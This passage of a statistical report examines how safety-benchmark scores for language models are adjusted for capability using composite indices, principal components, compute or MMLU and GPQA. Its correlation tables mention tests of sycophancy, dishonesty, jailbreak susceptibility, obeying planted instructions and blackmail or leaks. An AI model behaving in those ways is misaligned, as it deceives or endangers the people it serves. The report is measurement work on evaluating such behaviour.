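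ECI also uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. This suits an index of models' best performance, but when a safety test is run at low effort, it creates the same mismatch as an unequal token budget.

The last choice is between raw percentages and log-odds. On the raw scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 89% to 99%. In log-odds, the first gain is 0.41 and the second is 2.50. Log-odds usually describe ability better near the ends of a test, where each further point is harder to gain, but they also magnify random variation there. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so *The Price of Intelligence* first lowers a perfect score to 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9. On a 30-question test, a model that misses one question gets 3.4, so that question changes the score by 3.5, more than the difference between 20% and 80%. ECI trims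 scores in the same way, but its statistical model uses percentages and allows for less random variation near 0% and 100%. ECI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, so that no estimate depends only on extreme scores.

Scores need some adjustment on either scale. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, and it also allows for known errors in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its lower three tiers, so a model could legitimately score at most about 57%, which Epoch AI counts as full marks.

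### When the composite contains the safety test

If a composite capability score includes a safety test, adjusting that test's score for the composite subtracts part of the score from itself. Ruan and colleagues average eight benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, in their general-capability component. This did no harm because their aim was to predict performance on other tasks. But the adjustment would be circular if a researcher used the component to check whether a model is unusually truthful for its capability.

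Suppose that a safety score depends on capability K and on a safety property U, with K and U unrelated and each with a variance of 1:

S = 0.6K + 0.8U

A perfect adjustment would leave 0.8U. Suppose the covariate is the average of eight tests, some of which measure only K while the others behave exactly like S.

| Tests like S among the eight | What the residual contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80U |
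| 1 | 0.73U − 0.08K |
| 2 | 0.64U − 0.14K |
| 4 | 0.40U − 0.20K |

Including one such test in the composite removes little of the safety signal, but including four removes half of it. The residual also becomes negatively related to capability, so between two models with the same U, the more capable one looks less safe. Someone reading only the adjusted scores might conclude that capable models are dangerous, even though the pattern comes from the composite.

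The remedy is to refit the composite for each safety test under study, leaving out the benchmarks that overlap with it. For TruthfulQA, this means recalculating Ruan and colleagues' component from the other seven benchmarks. Deleting TruthfulQA's column while keeping the old weights is not quite enough, because TruthfulQA scores affected the other benchmarks' weights.

Deciding which tests overlap with the safety test requires judgement about their content. Dropping every test that correlates strongly with the safety test would often remove the best capability tests, so the adjusted safety score would again partly reflect capability. It is better to drop tests that share questions or a scoring target with the safety test. ECI includes SimpleQA Verified, which checks short factual answers and should be left out when adjusting a factuality test. It also includes Adversarial NLI, which uses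 language problems written to fool models and should be left out when adjusting a robustness test. Another ECI test, Cybench, is a set of hacking challenges, and a safety score that counts poor hacking performance as safe would measure the same skill in reverse.

One test among 59 has little influence on the estimate for a frontier model with dozens of scores, but it may account for a quarter of the estimate for a model with only the minimum of four. Leaving a test out may also push such a model below the minimum or remove a link between old and new models, so it is worth checking how much the other ability estimates change after the refit.

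Smaller composites give each test more influence. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, a composite from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, combined ten evaluations. They included the newly added AA-Omniscience, which tests whether a model can recall facts without guessing. A safety researcher might count a refusal to guess as honesty. Adjusting honesty scores for the whole index would then remove some of the honesty differences the researcher wants to measure. The researcher can avoid this by recalculating the index from the other nine evaluations.

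### When the index changes

A capability index needs new tests to remain useful. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks. An earlier copy of Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number in ECI at 41, and the current list has 59. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new data can shift a model's score slightly even if nobody has retested it.

In the chain of P, Q and R, suppose a tester corrects Q's score on the old test from 88% to 82%. Q is then only about 1.5 units above the old test's difficulty, so the estimates of the new test's difficulty and R's ability both fall by half a unit. If safety scores rise by ten points per unit, R's expected safety score falls by about five points relative to P's. R now looks about five points safer, although nobody has retested P or R. A single correction matters much less in ECI, because many models connect the tests.

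Scores differ more between versions of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1 in August 2026, and 51 on version 4.3 about a month later. The score fell because the index changed. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which the company considered saturated, added two tests of work with documents and other office tasks, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see in advance. Version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a test of workflow automation.

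An equal fall for every model would not have changed the residuals, but scores fell by different amounts. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June and 50 on version 4.3, so Opus 5's lead over it shrank from about three points to one. (The June and August figures come from slightly different versions, and the August update raised scores a little.) The June version also gave more weight to agentic tasks, and the September versions went further, so adjusting for the newer index is closer to adjusting for skill at office work than adjusting for the older one was.

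The worst error is to mix versions. With a slope of 0.6, using the August table for Opus 5's capability and the September table for a newer model's would make Opus 5's expected safety score 7.2 points too high relative to the newer model's. This mistake is easy to make with an older table because both columns are named "Intelligence Index". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka avoids it in his gallery of model designs by keeping scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields.

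A published safety comparison should therefore give the version and date of its capability index and include a copy of the scores it used. When a new version appears, the authors can rerun the regression with the same safety scores, so that any change in a residual comes from the index. The old version won't cover new models, so a comparison that continues over several years needs a set of models scored on both versions.

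## How much variance one capability factor explains

Replacing a table of benchmark results with one number per model loses information, though less when the results are strongly correlated across benchmarks. Researchers usually measure how much information is kept by the variance explained, which is the variance of the PC1 scores divided by the total variance of all the standardized benchmark scores. In the worked example with Ash, Beech, Hazel and Oak, PC1 had a variance of 1.8 out of a total of 2, so it explained 90% of the variance.

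Estimates for real models vary widely. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used factor analysis on 29 models and found three abilities, which were comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong general factor in 591 models from a public leaderboard. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested models in Danish. Two papers from 2026 use more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh) took scores from Artificial Analysis, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer) took them mainly from developers' reports.

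| Study | Date | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, three rotated factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, general factor plus one group factor | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 | 77 base models | 8 | PC1 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | Base models | 12 | PC1 | 78.3% |
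| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | 26 chat models | 12 | PC1 | 70.8% |
| Holm and colleagues | 2024 | 83 | 8 | PC1 | 75% |
| Kearns | 2025 | 4,395 | 18 at a time | PC1 | At least 73% |
| Epoch AI | Undated | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | PC1, after filling gaps | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 2026 | 19 | 5 | PC1 | 90% |

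### The number of tests and how closely they agree

Suppose that p tests all have the same correlation r with one another. PC1 then gives each test a weight of 1/√p. The variance of the weighted sum is 1/p times the sum of every entry in the correlation matrix, which contains p ones and p(p − 1) copies of r. That comes to 1 + (p − 1)r. The total variance of the tests is p, so

share explained by PC1 = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

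If each pair of twelve capability tests has a correlation of 0.675, one factor explains 70% of the variance in their scores. Ren and colleagues reported that average correlation among their capability tests, and their figure for the variance explained in chat models is close to 70%.

Real correlations are never all equal, so putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for PC1's share. PC1 uses the weights that produce the most variance, so it explains at least as much as equal weights would.

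The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, PC1 explains 75% of the variance in two tests, 60% in five and 54% in twelve. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, PC1 explains at least 20% with five tests and at least 8% with twelve. But the number of tests accounts for little of the gap between Krakauer's 90% and the other estimates. His five tests must have an average correlation of about 0.875, and twelve tests with the same average correlation would still give 89%.

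### Which models and which tests

Test scores correlate more strongly when the models range from very weak to very strong. Suppose each of twelve tests measures a model's ability plus its own error, which has a standard deviation of 1. If ability has a standard deviation of 2, any two tests correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 and PC1 explains 82% of the variance. If a researcher keeps only models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of ability is 1, the same tests correlate at 0.5 and PC1 explains 54%.

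Epoch AI gives a real example on its page on benchmark correlations. METR's time-horizon results, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models this far apart in the same order.

To estimate how much of his 90% comes from this steady improvement, Krakauer fitted a straight line from release date to each test's scores and analysed what was left. Release date alone accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a test's scores. With the trend removed, all the tests still correlated positively with one another, but PC1's share of the variance fell to 77%. The 77% figure is more relevant to a safety researcher comparing models released at about the same time.

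Including similar tests also raises the share of variance that one factor explains. Three of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests are groups of MMLU subjects, such as law, medicine and marketing, and these correlate with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. The lowest correlation between any two tests in the set is 0.35. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated their general factor. They also point out that benchmarks for language models are long, with a median of 300 questions in their set, so random error lowers the correlations less than it does in tests of people. The average correlation was 0.73 for all twelve tests and 0.63 for the six shortest, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests.

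Adding one benchmark can change the result a lot. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro to his five tests, only nine models had scores on all six, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. HumanEval, a programming test, had about the same weight in PC1 as the other tests (0.45), but its weight fell to 0.20. The change must come partly from losing ten models and partly from the new test, and the published analysis doesn't separate the two.

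Epoch AI's two results are harder to reconcile. The median rank correlation on its correlations page is 0.73, which implies a share of about 75% under the formula, but in its principal component analysis PC1 explained only about half of the variance. The correlations page leaves out benchmarks that have too few models in common. The component analysis includes only benchmarks created since 2023, some of which test vision and computer use, and many missing scores have to be estimated from each model's nearest neighbours. This could raise PC1's share if those neighbours are about as capable overall, because the estimates would then follow general ability. It could lower the share if a few shared scores are a poor guide to which models are similar, because the estimates would then add noise.

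### Differences in method

Factor analysis leaves out variance that is specific to one test, while PC1 includes some of it. If every pair of p tests has the same correlation r, a single factor explains a share r of the total variance and PC1 explains r + (1 − r)/p. For the twelve tests with a correlation of 0.675, the shares are 67.5% and 70.2%, so this difference alone is small.

A general factor explains less of the variance when some of the tests also share a group factor. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 implies that PC1 would explain at least 75% of the variance in their data. Their general factor explains only 65.6% because they gave the knowledge and reading tests a separate group factor, which accounts for part of what those tests have in common.

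The figures from Burnell and colleagues look lower still because they rotated their three factors, turning the axes so that each lined up with a group of tasks. Rotation leaves the total variance explained at 82% but divides what all the tasks share among the three factors, so the largest explains only 33%. The data still contain a sizeable general component, because the average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, which means PC1 would explain at least 58% of the variance. The division into three factors is also uncertain, since 29 models are very few for 27 tasks and the factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.90.

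Some percentages use a different total. Holm and colleagues report that PC1 explains 75% of the variance in their Danish results, and that one factor explains 93% to 95% of it. In their comparison of five leaderboards, the shares of the top two factors add up to exactly 100% in three cases, so these are probably shares of the variance that the factors explain together rather than of the total variance in the scores. Measured that way, the general factor looks much stronger than it would in the table above.

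PC1 can be a reliable covariate even when it explains a modest share of the variance. If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, PC1 explains 54% of their variance, but the earlier formula for averages gives it a reliability of 0.92 as a measure of what the tests have in common. Similarly, in Ilić and Gignac's results, the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance in individual tests but about 94% of the variance in their combined score.

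### How many factors there are

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components are more than noise. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any relation between the tests, and calculate the components again. They repeat this thousands of times to see how large each component gets by chance. A component from the original scores counts only if it is larger than, for example, 95% of its shuffled counterparts.

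A component's eigenvalue is its variance, and the eigenvalues of standardized tests add up to the number of tests. For Krakauer's 19 models and five tests, PC1's eigenvalue was 4.50, well above the parallel analysis threshold of 2.06 obtained by shuffling. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.35, far below its threshold of 1.48, but it could not have passed because PC1 left only 0.50 for the other four components together. Failing parallel analysis is therefore weak evidence against a second ability when there are few tests and a strong PC1.

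Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor this way. Holm and colleagues also found one in their Danish results, but two in each of four other leaderboards they examined. Kearns found five in 19 reasoning tasks taken by 4,395 models, a sample large enough to distinguish quite small factors from noise. So the number of factors found depends partly on how many models a researcher has.

Parallel analysis of Ilić and Gignac's data suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly, so they added the factor for knowledge and reading. They note that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

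### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided his models into four periods and calculated PC1 separately for each, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
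| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers in the second period used much the same method, training larger models on more text, so their models improved on all the tests together. Later they specialized, for example in long chains of reasoning or in code, and scores on different tests became less correlated.

The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. With so few, two unrelated tests typically have a correlation of around 0.6, positive or negative, and PC1 would explain about 60% of the variance in four unrelated tests on average. The observed 64% is only slightly higher. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and parallel analysis can't be run on them.

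He puts more weight on the fall between the two middle periods, which was larger, from 92% to 77%, when he included GPQA Diamond. Each of these periods is short, so steady improvement over time can't explain much of the difference. But each contains only seven or eight models. With seven models, a 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96, so chance could account for a good part of the fall. Ceiling effects could too. If most new models score near the top of GSM8K, its correlation with other tests drops even if no developer has specialized.

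When Krakauer pooled the models and added new ones in order of release, PC1's share of the variance on the four tests peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and was still 93.3% after the last models were added. Haznitrama and colleagues found a share of 75% in 156 models, which is also evidence against a collapse, although their collection probably mixes strong and weak models. A general factor can explain much of the variance across a broad collection but far less among this year's leading models, so a researcher who adjusts safety scores for frontier models should calculate the share for those models alone.

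### What the general factor leaves out

In Ruan and colleagues' data, two more components raise the variance explained from nearly 80% to about 97%. One emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the other mostly programming. After removing PC1, Krakauer found that MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were negatively correlated (−0.80).

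Most of the negative correlations follow from the method, though Krakauer reads them as trade-offs in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another. PC1 is close to an average of the tests, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one test must be offset by negative scores on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The two pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are better evidence of separate skills, although the data cover only 19 models.

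Epoch AI's second component is more relevant to safety tests. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), all tests in which a model acts over many steps. Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic work. The component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have made models from one developer look more alike than they are.

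Only one of the tests that dominate this second component, the FrontierMath tier, is also among the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's PC1. A researcher who adjusts an agent-safety test for PC1 is therefore adjusting mostly for other skills.

Two invented models, Maple and Willow, have the same PC1 score and safety training. Maple is 1.5 units above average on the agentic component, and Willow is 1.5 units below. Both have an expected safety score of 55. Suppose each unit of agentic skill changes the safety score by four points.

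| Model | Score if agentic skill helps | Residual | Score if agentic skill hurts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 61 | +6 | 49 | −6 |
| Willow | 49 | −6 | 61 | +6 |

Agentic skill would raise a model's safety score on a test that penalizes accidents, such as deleting the wrong file, because a more skilled agent makes fewer of them, but would lower it on a test that counts how many harmful tasks the agent finishes. Maple's developer would get six points of credit on the first test and six points of blame on the second, although its safety work is no different from that of Willow's developer. Averaging over several models from each developer wouldn't remove the error if all of a developer's models deviate in the same direction on this component, as Epoch AI found for Claude.

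Post-training can also improve one ability while weakening another, and a single score combines the two changes. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50).

### Whether the general factor is just model size

Kearns warns that a latent variable can be little more than a proxy for parameter count, and his warning applies to the dominant factor in these studies, PC1. An ordinary factor analysis doesn't include model size as a variable, so the effect of size ends up in one large factor. If he is right, adjusting safety scores for PC1 is little better than adjusting them for parameter count.

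He tested this on Open LLM Leaderboard results for 19 tasks from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In a standard five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. The logarithm of parameter count explained just under half of the variance between models on this factor (R² = 0.47).

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In simplified form:

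test scores = L × (w log n + ε) + error

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly each capability grows with size, ε is the part of a capability that size doesn't predict, and L links the capabilities to the tests. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for their levelling off at the top and bottom. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The factor that appears in the smallest models involves simple counting and parsing, the next to appear involves sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the last involves keeping track of changes over many steps.

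Including size improved the model by AIC and BIC, the two usual criteria for balancing fit against complexity. Kearns takes this to mean that the general factor was illusory. But he also fitted a version with transformed scores and without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same shares as with size included. So the dominant factor broke up because of the transformation.

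A simpler check in the same study also suggests that general ability involves more than size. Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from each task's scores and correlated the remaining scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34, so most of the general factor remained. Ilić and Gignac likewise found a correlation of only 0.54 between parameter count and their general factor, so size explained about 29% of the factor's variance in a linear fit.

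Kearns also compared how well each approach predicts results on a new task. He left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. His model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the average gain came from a single task. Capability estimates from other tests predicted the left-out task far better than parameter count did, which is a good reason to prefer them as the covariate when the aim is to compare equally capable models.

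### One ability or many raised together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers raise them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, so a strong general factor doesn't show which explanation is right. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence since the early twentieth century, as Krakauer recounts.

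Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's models became very good at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees the large sums developers spend on specialized training data as stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because training on one kind of task may also help with others.

In the deep world, PC1 should work as a covariate even for a safety test that requires skills no benchmark covers, because those skills depend on the same ability. In the contingent world, it works only if developers happened to improve those skills at the same pace as the rest. Developers could also be improving safety training alongside everything else, and the adjustment would then remove real safety gains, as in the earlier example with release dates.

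Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on, to see whether its scores still follow the general factor. Developers don't publish their training data, so it's hard to know which benchmarks are unusual. The study by Haznitrama and colleagues is a partial example. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, multiple-choice puzzles in which the model completes a pattern of images. Both correlations are uncertain with only ten models, and the puzzle scores also depend on how well a model reads images.

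### Variance explained in a safety test

All of these percentages describe capability tests. How much of a safety test's variance the covariate explains is a separate matter, and the answer is the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.81 explains 66% of the variance and leaves about a third. A correlation of 0.40 explains 16% and leaves 84%. (For rank correlations, these are shares of the variance in ranks.)

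Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. After adjustment, the residuals have a standard deviation of 5.9 points with the higher correlation and 9.2 with the lower one. So even when a safety test tracks capability closely, the remaining differences between models are more than half as large as the original ones.

A covariate that explains half the variance in a broad set of capability tests can explain more of the variance in a safety test than one that explains 90% of the variance in five capability tests. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, BBQ (social bias) and TruthfulQA, which researchers often use as safety tests, had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, slightly above GSM8K. Reasoning explained only 17% of the variance across all tasks, the least of their three factors, but a researcher adjusting those two tests for capability would need it more than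 the other two factors.

The variance that the covariate leaves unexplained includes more than safety. For the test with a correlation of 0.40, 84% of the variance is unexplained. If an agentic component unrelated to PC1 has a correlation of 0.5 with the same test, it accounts for 25% of the total variance. If the test has a reliability of 0.9, random error accounts for another 10%. The remaining 49% reflects safety training and other unmeasured factors.

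## How verdicts on safety benchmarks change with the covariate

In 2024, Ren and colleagues correlated twenty safety scores with two covariates, their twelve-test capability score and training compute. A higher safety score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse. Nine of the twenty pairs of correlations show this pattern.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with compute |
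|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with altered wording | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| TAP | Resistance to jailbreaks | −42.8% | −22.5% |
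| BBQ (ambiguous) | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal decisions across groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Replacing the capability score with compute barely changed the strong correlations. Twelve of the twenty safety scores have a correlation with the capability score above 60% in absolute value, and none of those correlations changed by more than 4.6 points. The other eight are all below 50% in absolute value. Six of them moved 16 to 26 points towards zero, while those for Discrim-Eval and AdvGLUE++ hardly changed.

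Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. When compute is the covariate, the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and TAP cross 40% in magnitude, but the verdict on both tests stays the same because Ren and colleagues count every negative correlation as low. They worry that developers will present capability gains as safety gains, which is possible only if the safety score rises with capability.

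The size of the slope matters as well as its sign, since a steep downward line changes the residuals as much as a steep upward one. On TAP, the expected score is about 0.43 standard deviations below average for a model one standard deviation above average in capability, but only 0.23 below for a model one standard deviation above average in compute.

### The models changed too

The two columns of correlations don't cover the same models, because only 21 of the 26 chat models have compute figures. Part of each difference between the columns may therefore come from the five missing models. Dropping five of 26 models at random typically moves a correlation of 0.8 by about 0.03 and a correlation of 0.4 by about 0.08. So weak correlations would have moved more than strong ones even if the two covariates were equally good.

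The five missing models are probably not random. Mistral did not disclose how much text its models were trained on, so its three models are likely to be among them, including Mixtral 8x22B, the most capable of the 26. If those models were also easy to jailbreak, removing them would weaken the negative relation between capability and jailbreak resistance. All three jailbreak tests in the comparison did shift in that direction, and Wang and colleagues later found that another Mistral model, Mistral-Large, had the lowest jailbreak safety of 41 models. This explanation is a guess, but recalculating the first column on the 21 models with known compute would test it.

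Random error in the compute estimates alone can't explain the pattern, because it would shrink every correlation by the same factor. The factor that shrinks TAP's correlation from 42.8% to 22.5% in magnitude would shrink TruthfulQA's from 81.2% to about 43%.

Changing the set of models can shift a benchmark's correlation with capability far more than replacing the capability score with compute. Ren and colleagues also ran their analysis on base models, with a capability score built from the same twelve tests. CrowS-Pairs had a correlation of −31.6% among base models and +28.5% among chat models. For BBQ's ambiguous questions, the sign changed in the opposite direction, from +30.8% to −37.3%. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models.

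The scoring rule can matter as much. For chat models, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 81.2% in its multiple-choice version, but 32.8% when models write their own answers and a judge grades only whether these are true. If two papers disagree about whether a benchmark tracks capability, differences in the kind of model and the scoring are worth checking before attributing the disagreement to the covariate.

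### MMLU and GPQA on the same twenty models

Wang and colleagues' July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks allows a cleaner comparison because it reports results for two covariates on one set of models. They used the official code to run four benchmarks, R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an outsider has planted in its data.

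For the covariate, Wang and colleagues started with scores that developers reported, then measured every model themselves on the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. In an exploratory component analysis, MMLU's loading was 0.42 with the reported scores and 0.74 with their own, so even the source of the MMLU scores affected the result.

Most of the adjusted results use the average of MMLU and GPQA, but the R-Judge results also include separate correlations with each test. All the figures are based on the same 20 models.

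| R-Judge score | Rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (official) | Catching unsafe records with few false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | Labelling both kinds correctly | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | Catching unsafe records | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | Passing harmless records | 0.16 | 0.07 |

MMLU accounts for about half of the variance in the models' ranks on R-Judge balanced accuracy, and GPQA for about a quarter. The difference doesn't depend on any single developer. Leaving out one developer at a time gives rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 for MMLU and 0.42 to 0.67 for GPQA. Luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the typical standard error on both tests was less than a fifth of the spread between models. R-Judge apparently tests abilities closer to those tested by MMLU.

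This is good evidence that the covariate alone can change the size of a correlation. It also differs from the pattern in the 2024 comparison, since the strong correlations moved most here. With a 40% cutoff, the verdict on recall would depend on the researcher's choice of exam, though by a small margin. The other three scores would get the same verdict with either exam.

The choice of R-Judge score changes the result more than the choice of exam. With MMLU as the covariate, the correlation is 0.76 for F1 and 0.16 for specificity. F1 is also a questionable safety score, because a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

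Wang and colleagues report no results adjusted for training compute or Arena ratings. They tried a test of tool use, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in a pilot, but found that it rewarded strict call syntax.

### More models, and one developer at a time

The audit's correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks weakened from −0.45 to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40. (The first figure was −0.44 before Wang and colleagues rescaled the capability scores for the larger group.) The covariate was the same both times, so the shift came from the change in models, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the covariate.

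Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07. Newer models may really differ, but the evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78. The mix of developers doesn't explain the change. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger group, keeping the original number from each developer, the median correlation was −0.17.

Chance could plausibly explain many differences of this kind. In the same audit, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

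Results within single developers vary even more.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

Four or five models per developer are weak evidence on their own. If capability and safety were unrelated, four models would still rank in exactly opposite order on the two measures one time in 24. But if the differences between developers are even partly real, a single regression line across all developers describes none of them well. For avoiding blackmail, the line would be nearly flat, so the adjustment would leave OpenAI's most capable models looking safe and Mistral's looking unsafe. No choice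 of covariate would fix that, because the relation between capability and safety would differ between developers.

### When a correlation can change sign

None of the safety scores in the 2024 comparison changes sign when compute replaces the capability score, and neither do the four R-Judge scores when GPQA replaces MMLU. How much protection there is against a change of sign depends on how closely the two covariates agree. Let s be a safety score's correlation with the first covariate, and let ρ be the correlation between the two covariates on the same models. The safety score's correlation with the second covariate must then lie between

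sρ − √((1 − s²)(1 − ρ²)) and sρ + √((1 − s²)(1 − ρ²))

because no set of models could produce the three correlations otherwise. For a positive s and ρ, the lower limit falls below zero only if s is smaller than √(1 − ρ²). The same limit applies to the size of a negative s.

| Correlation between the covariates (ρ) | A change of sign is possible if the first correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
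| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.62 | 0.78 |

The last row uses the correlation between Arena ratings and the capability score in the 2024 data. Replacing that score with Arena ratings could therefore reverse the sign of even a fairly strong correlation, although this isn't necessarily likely. The formula is also exact for rank correlations if all three are calculated from the same models.

The limits help with studies that report only one covariate. MASK, for example, found a rank correlation of −0.60 between honesty and training compute across 27 models. The correlation would stay negative if compute were replaced by any measure that correlates above 0.8 with it on those models. MASK's own accuracy score correlates with compute at 0.87, so if both figures cover the same models, the correlation between honesty and accuracy must lie between about −0.92 and −0.13. The main finding would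 therefore still hold with factual knowledge as the covariate instead of compute, though the correlation might be much weaker.

### What recent studies adjust for

Studies from 2026 rarely use the same covariate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models' GPQA Diamond scores with how often planted instructions took over an agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of attack but uses MMLU-Pro. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives agents missing, irrelevant or wrong information and compares the loss of performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The results below have the sign reversed where needed so that higher means safer.

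| Study | Models | Covariate | Safety outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | 27 | Training compute | Honesty | −0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 | Average of MMLU and GPQA | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 | Average of MMLU and GPQA | Jailbreak safety | +0.08 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | GPQA Diamond | Resisting planted instructions | +0.31 |
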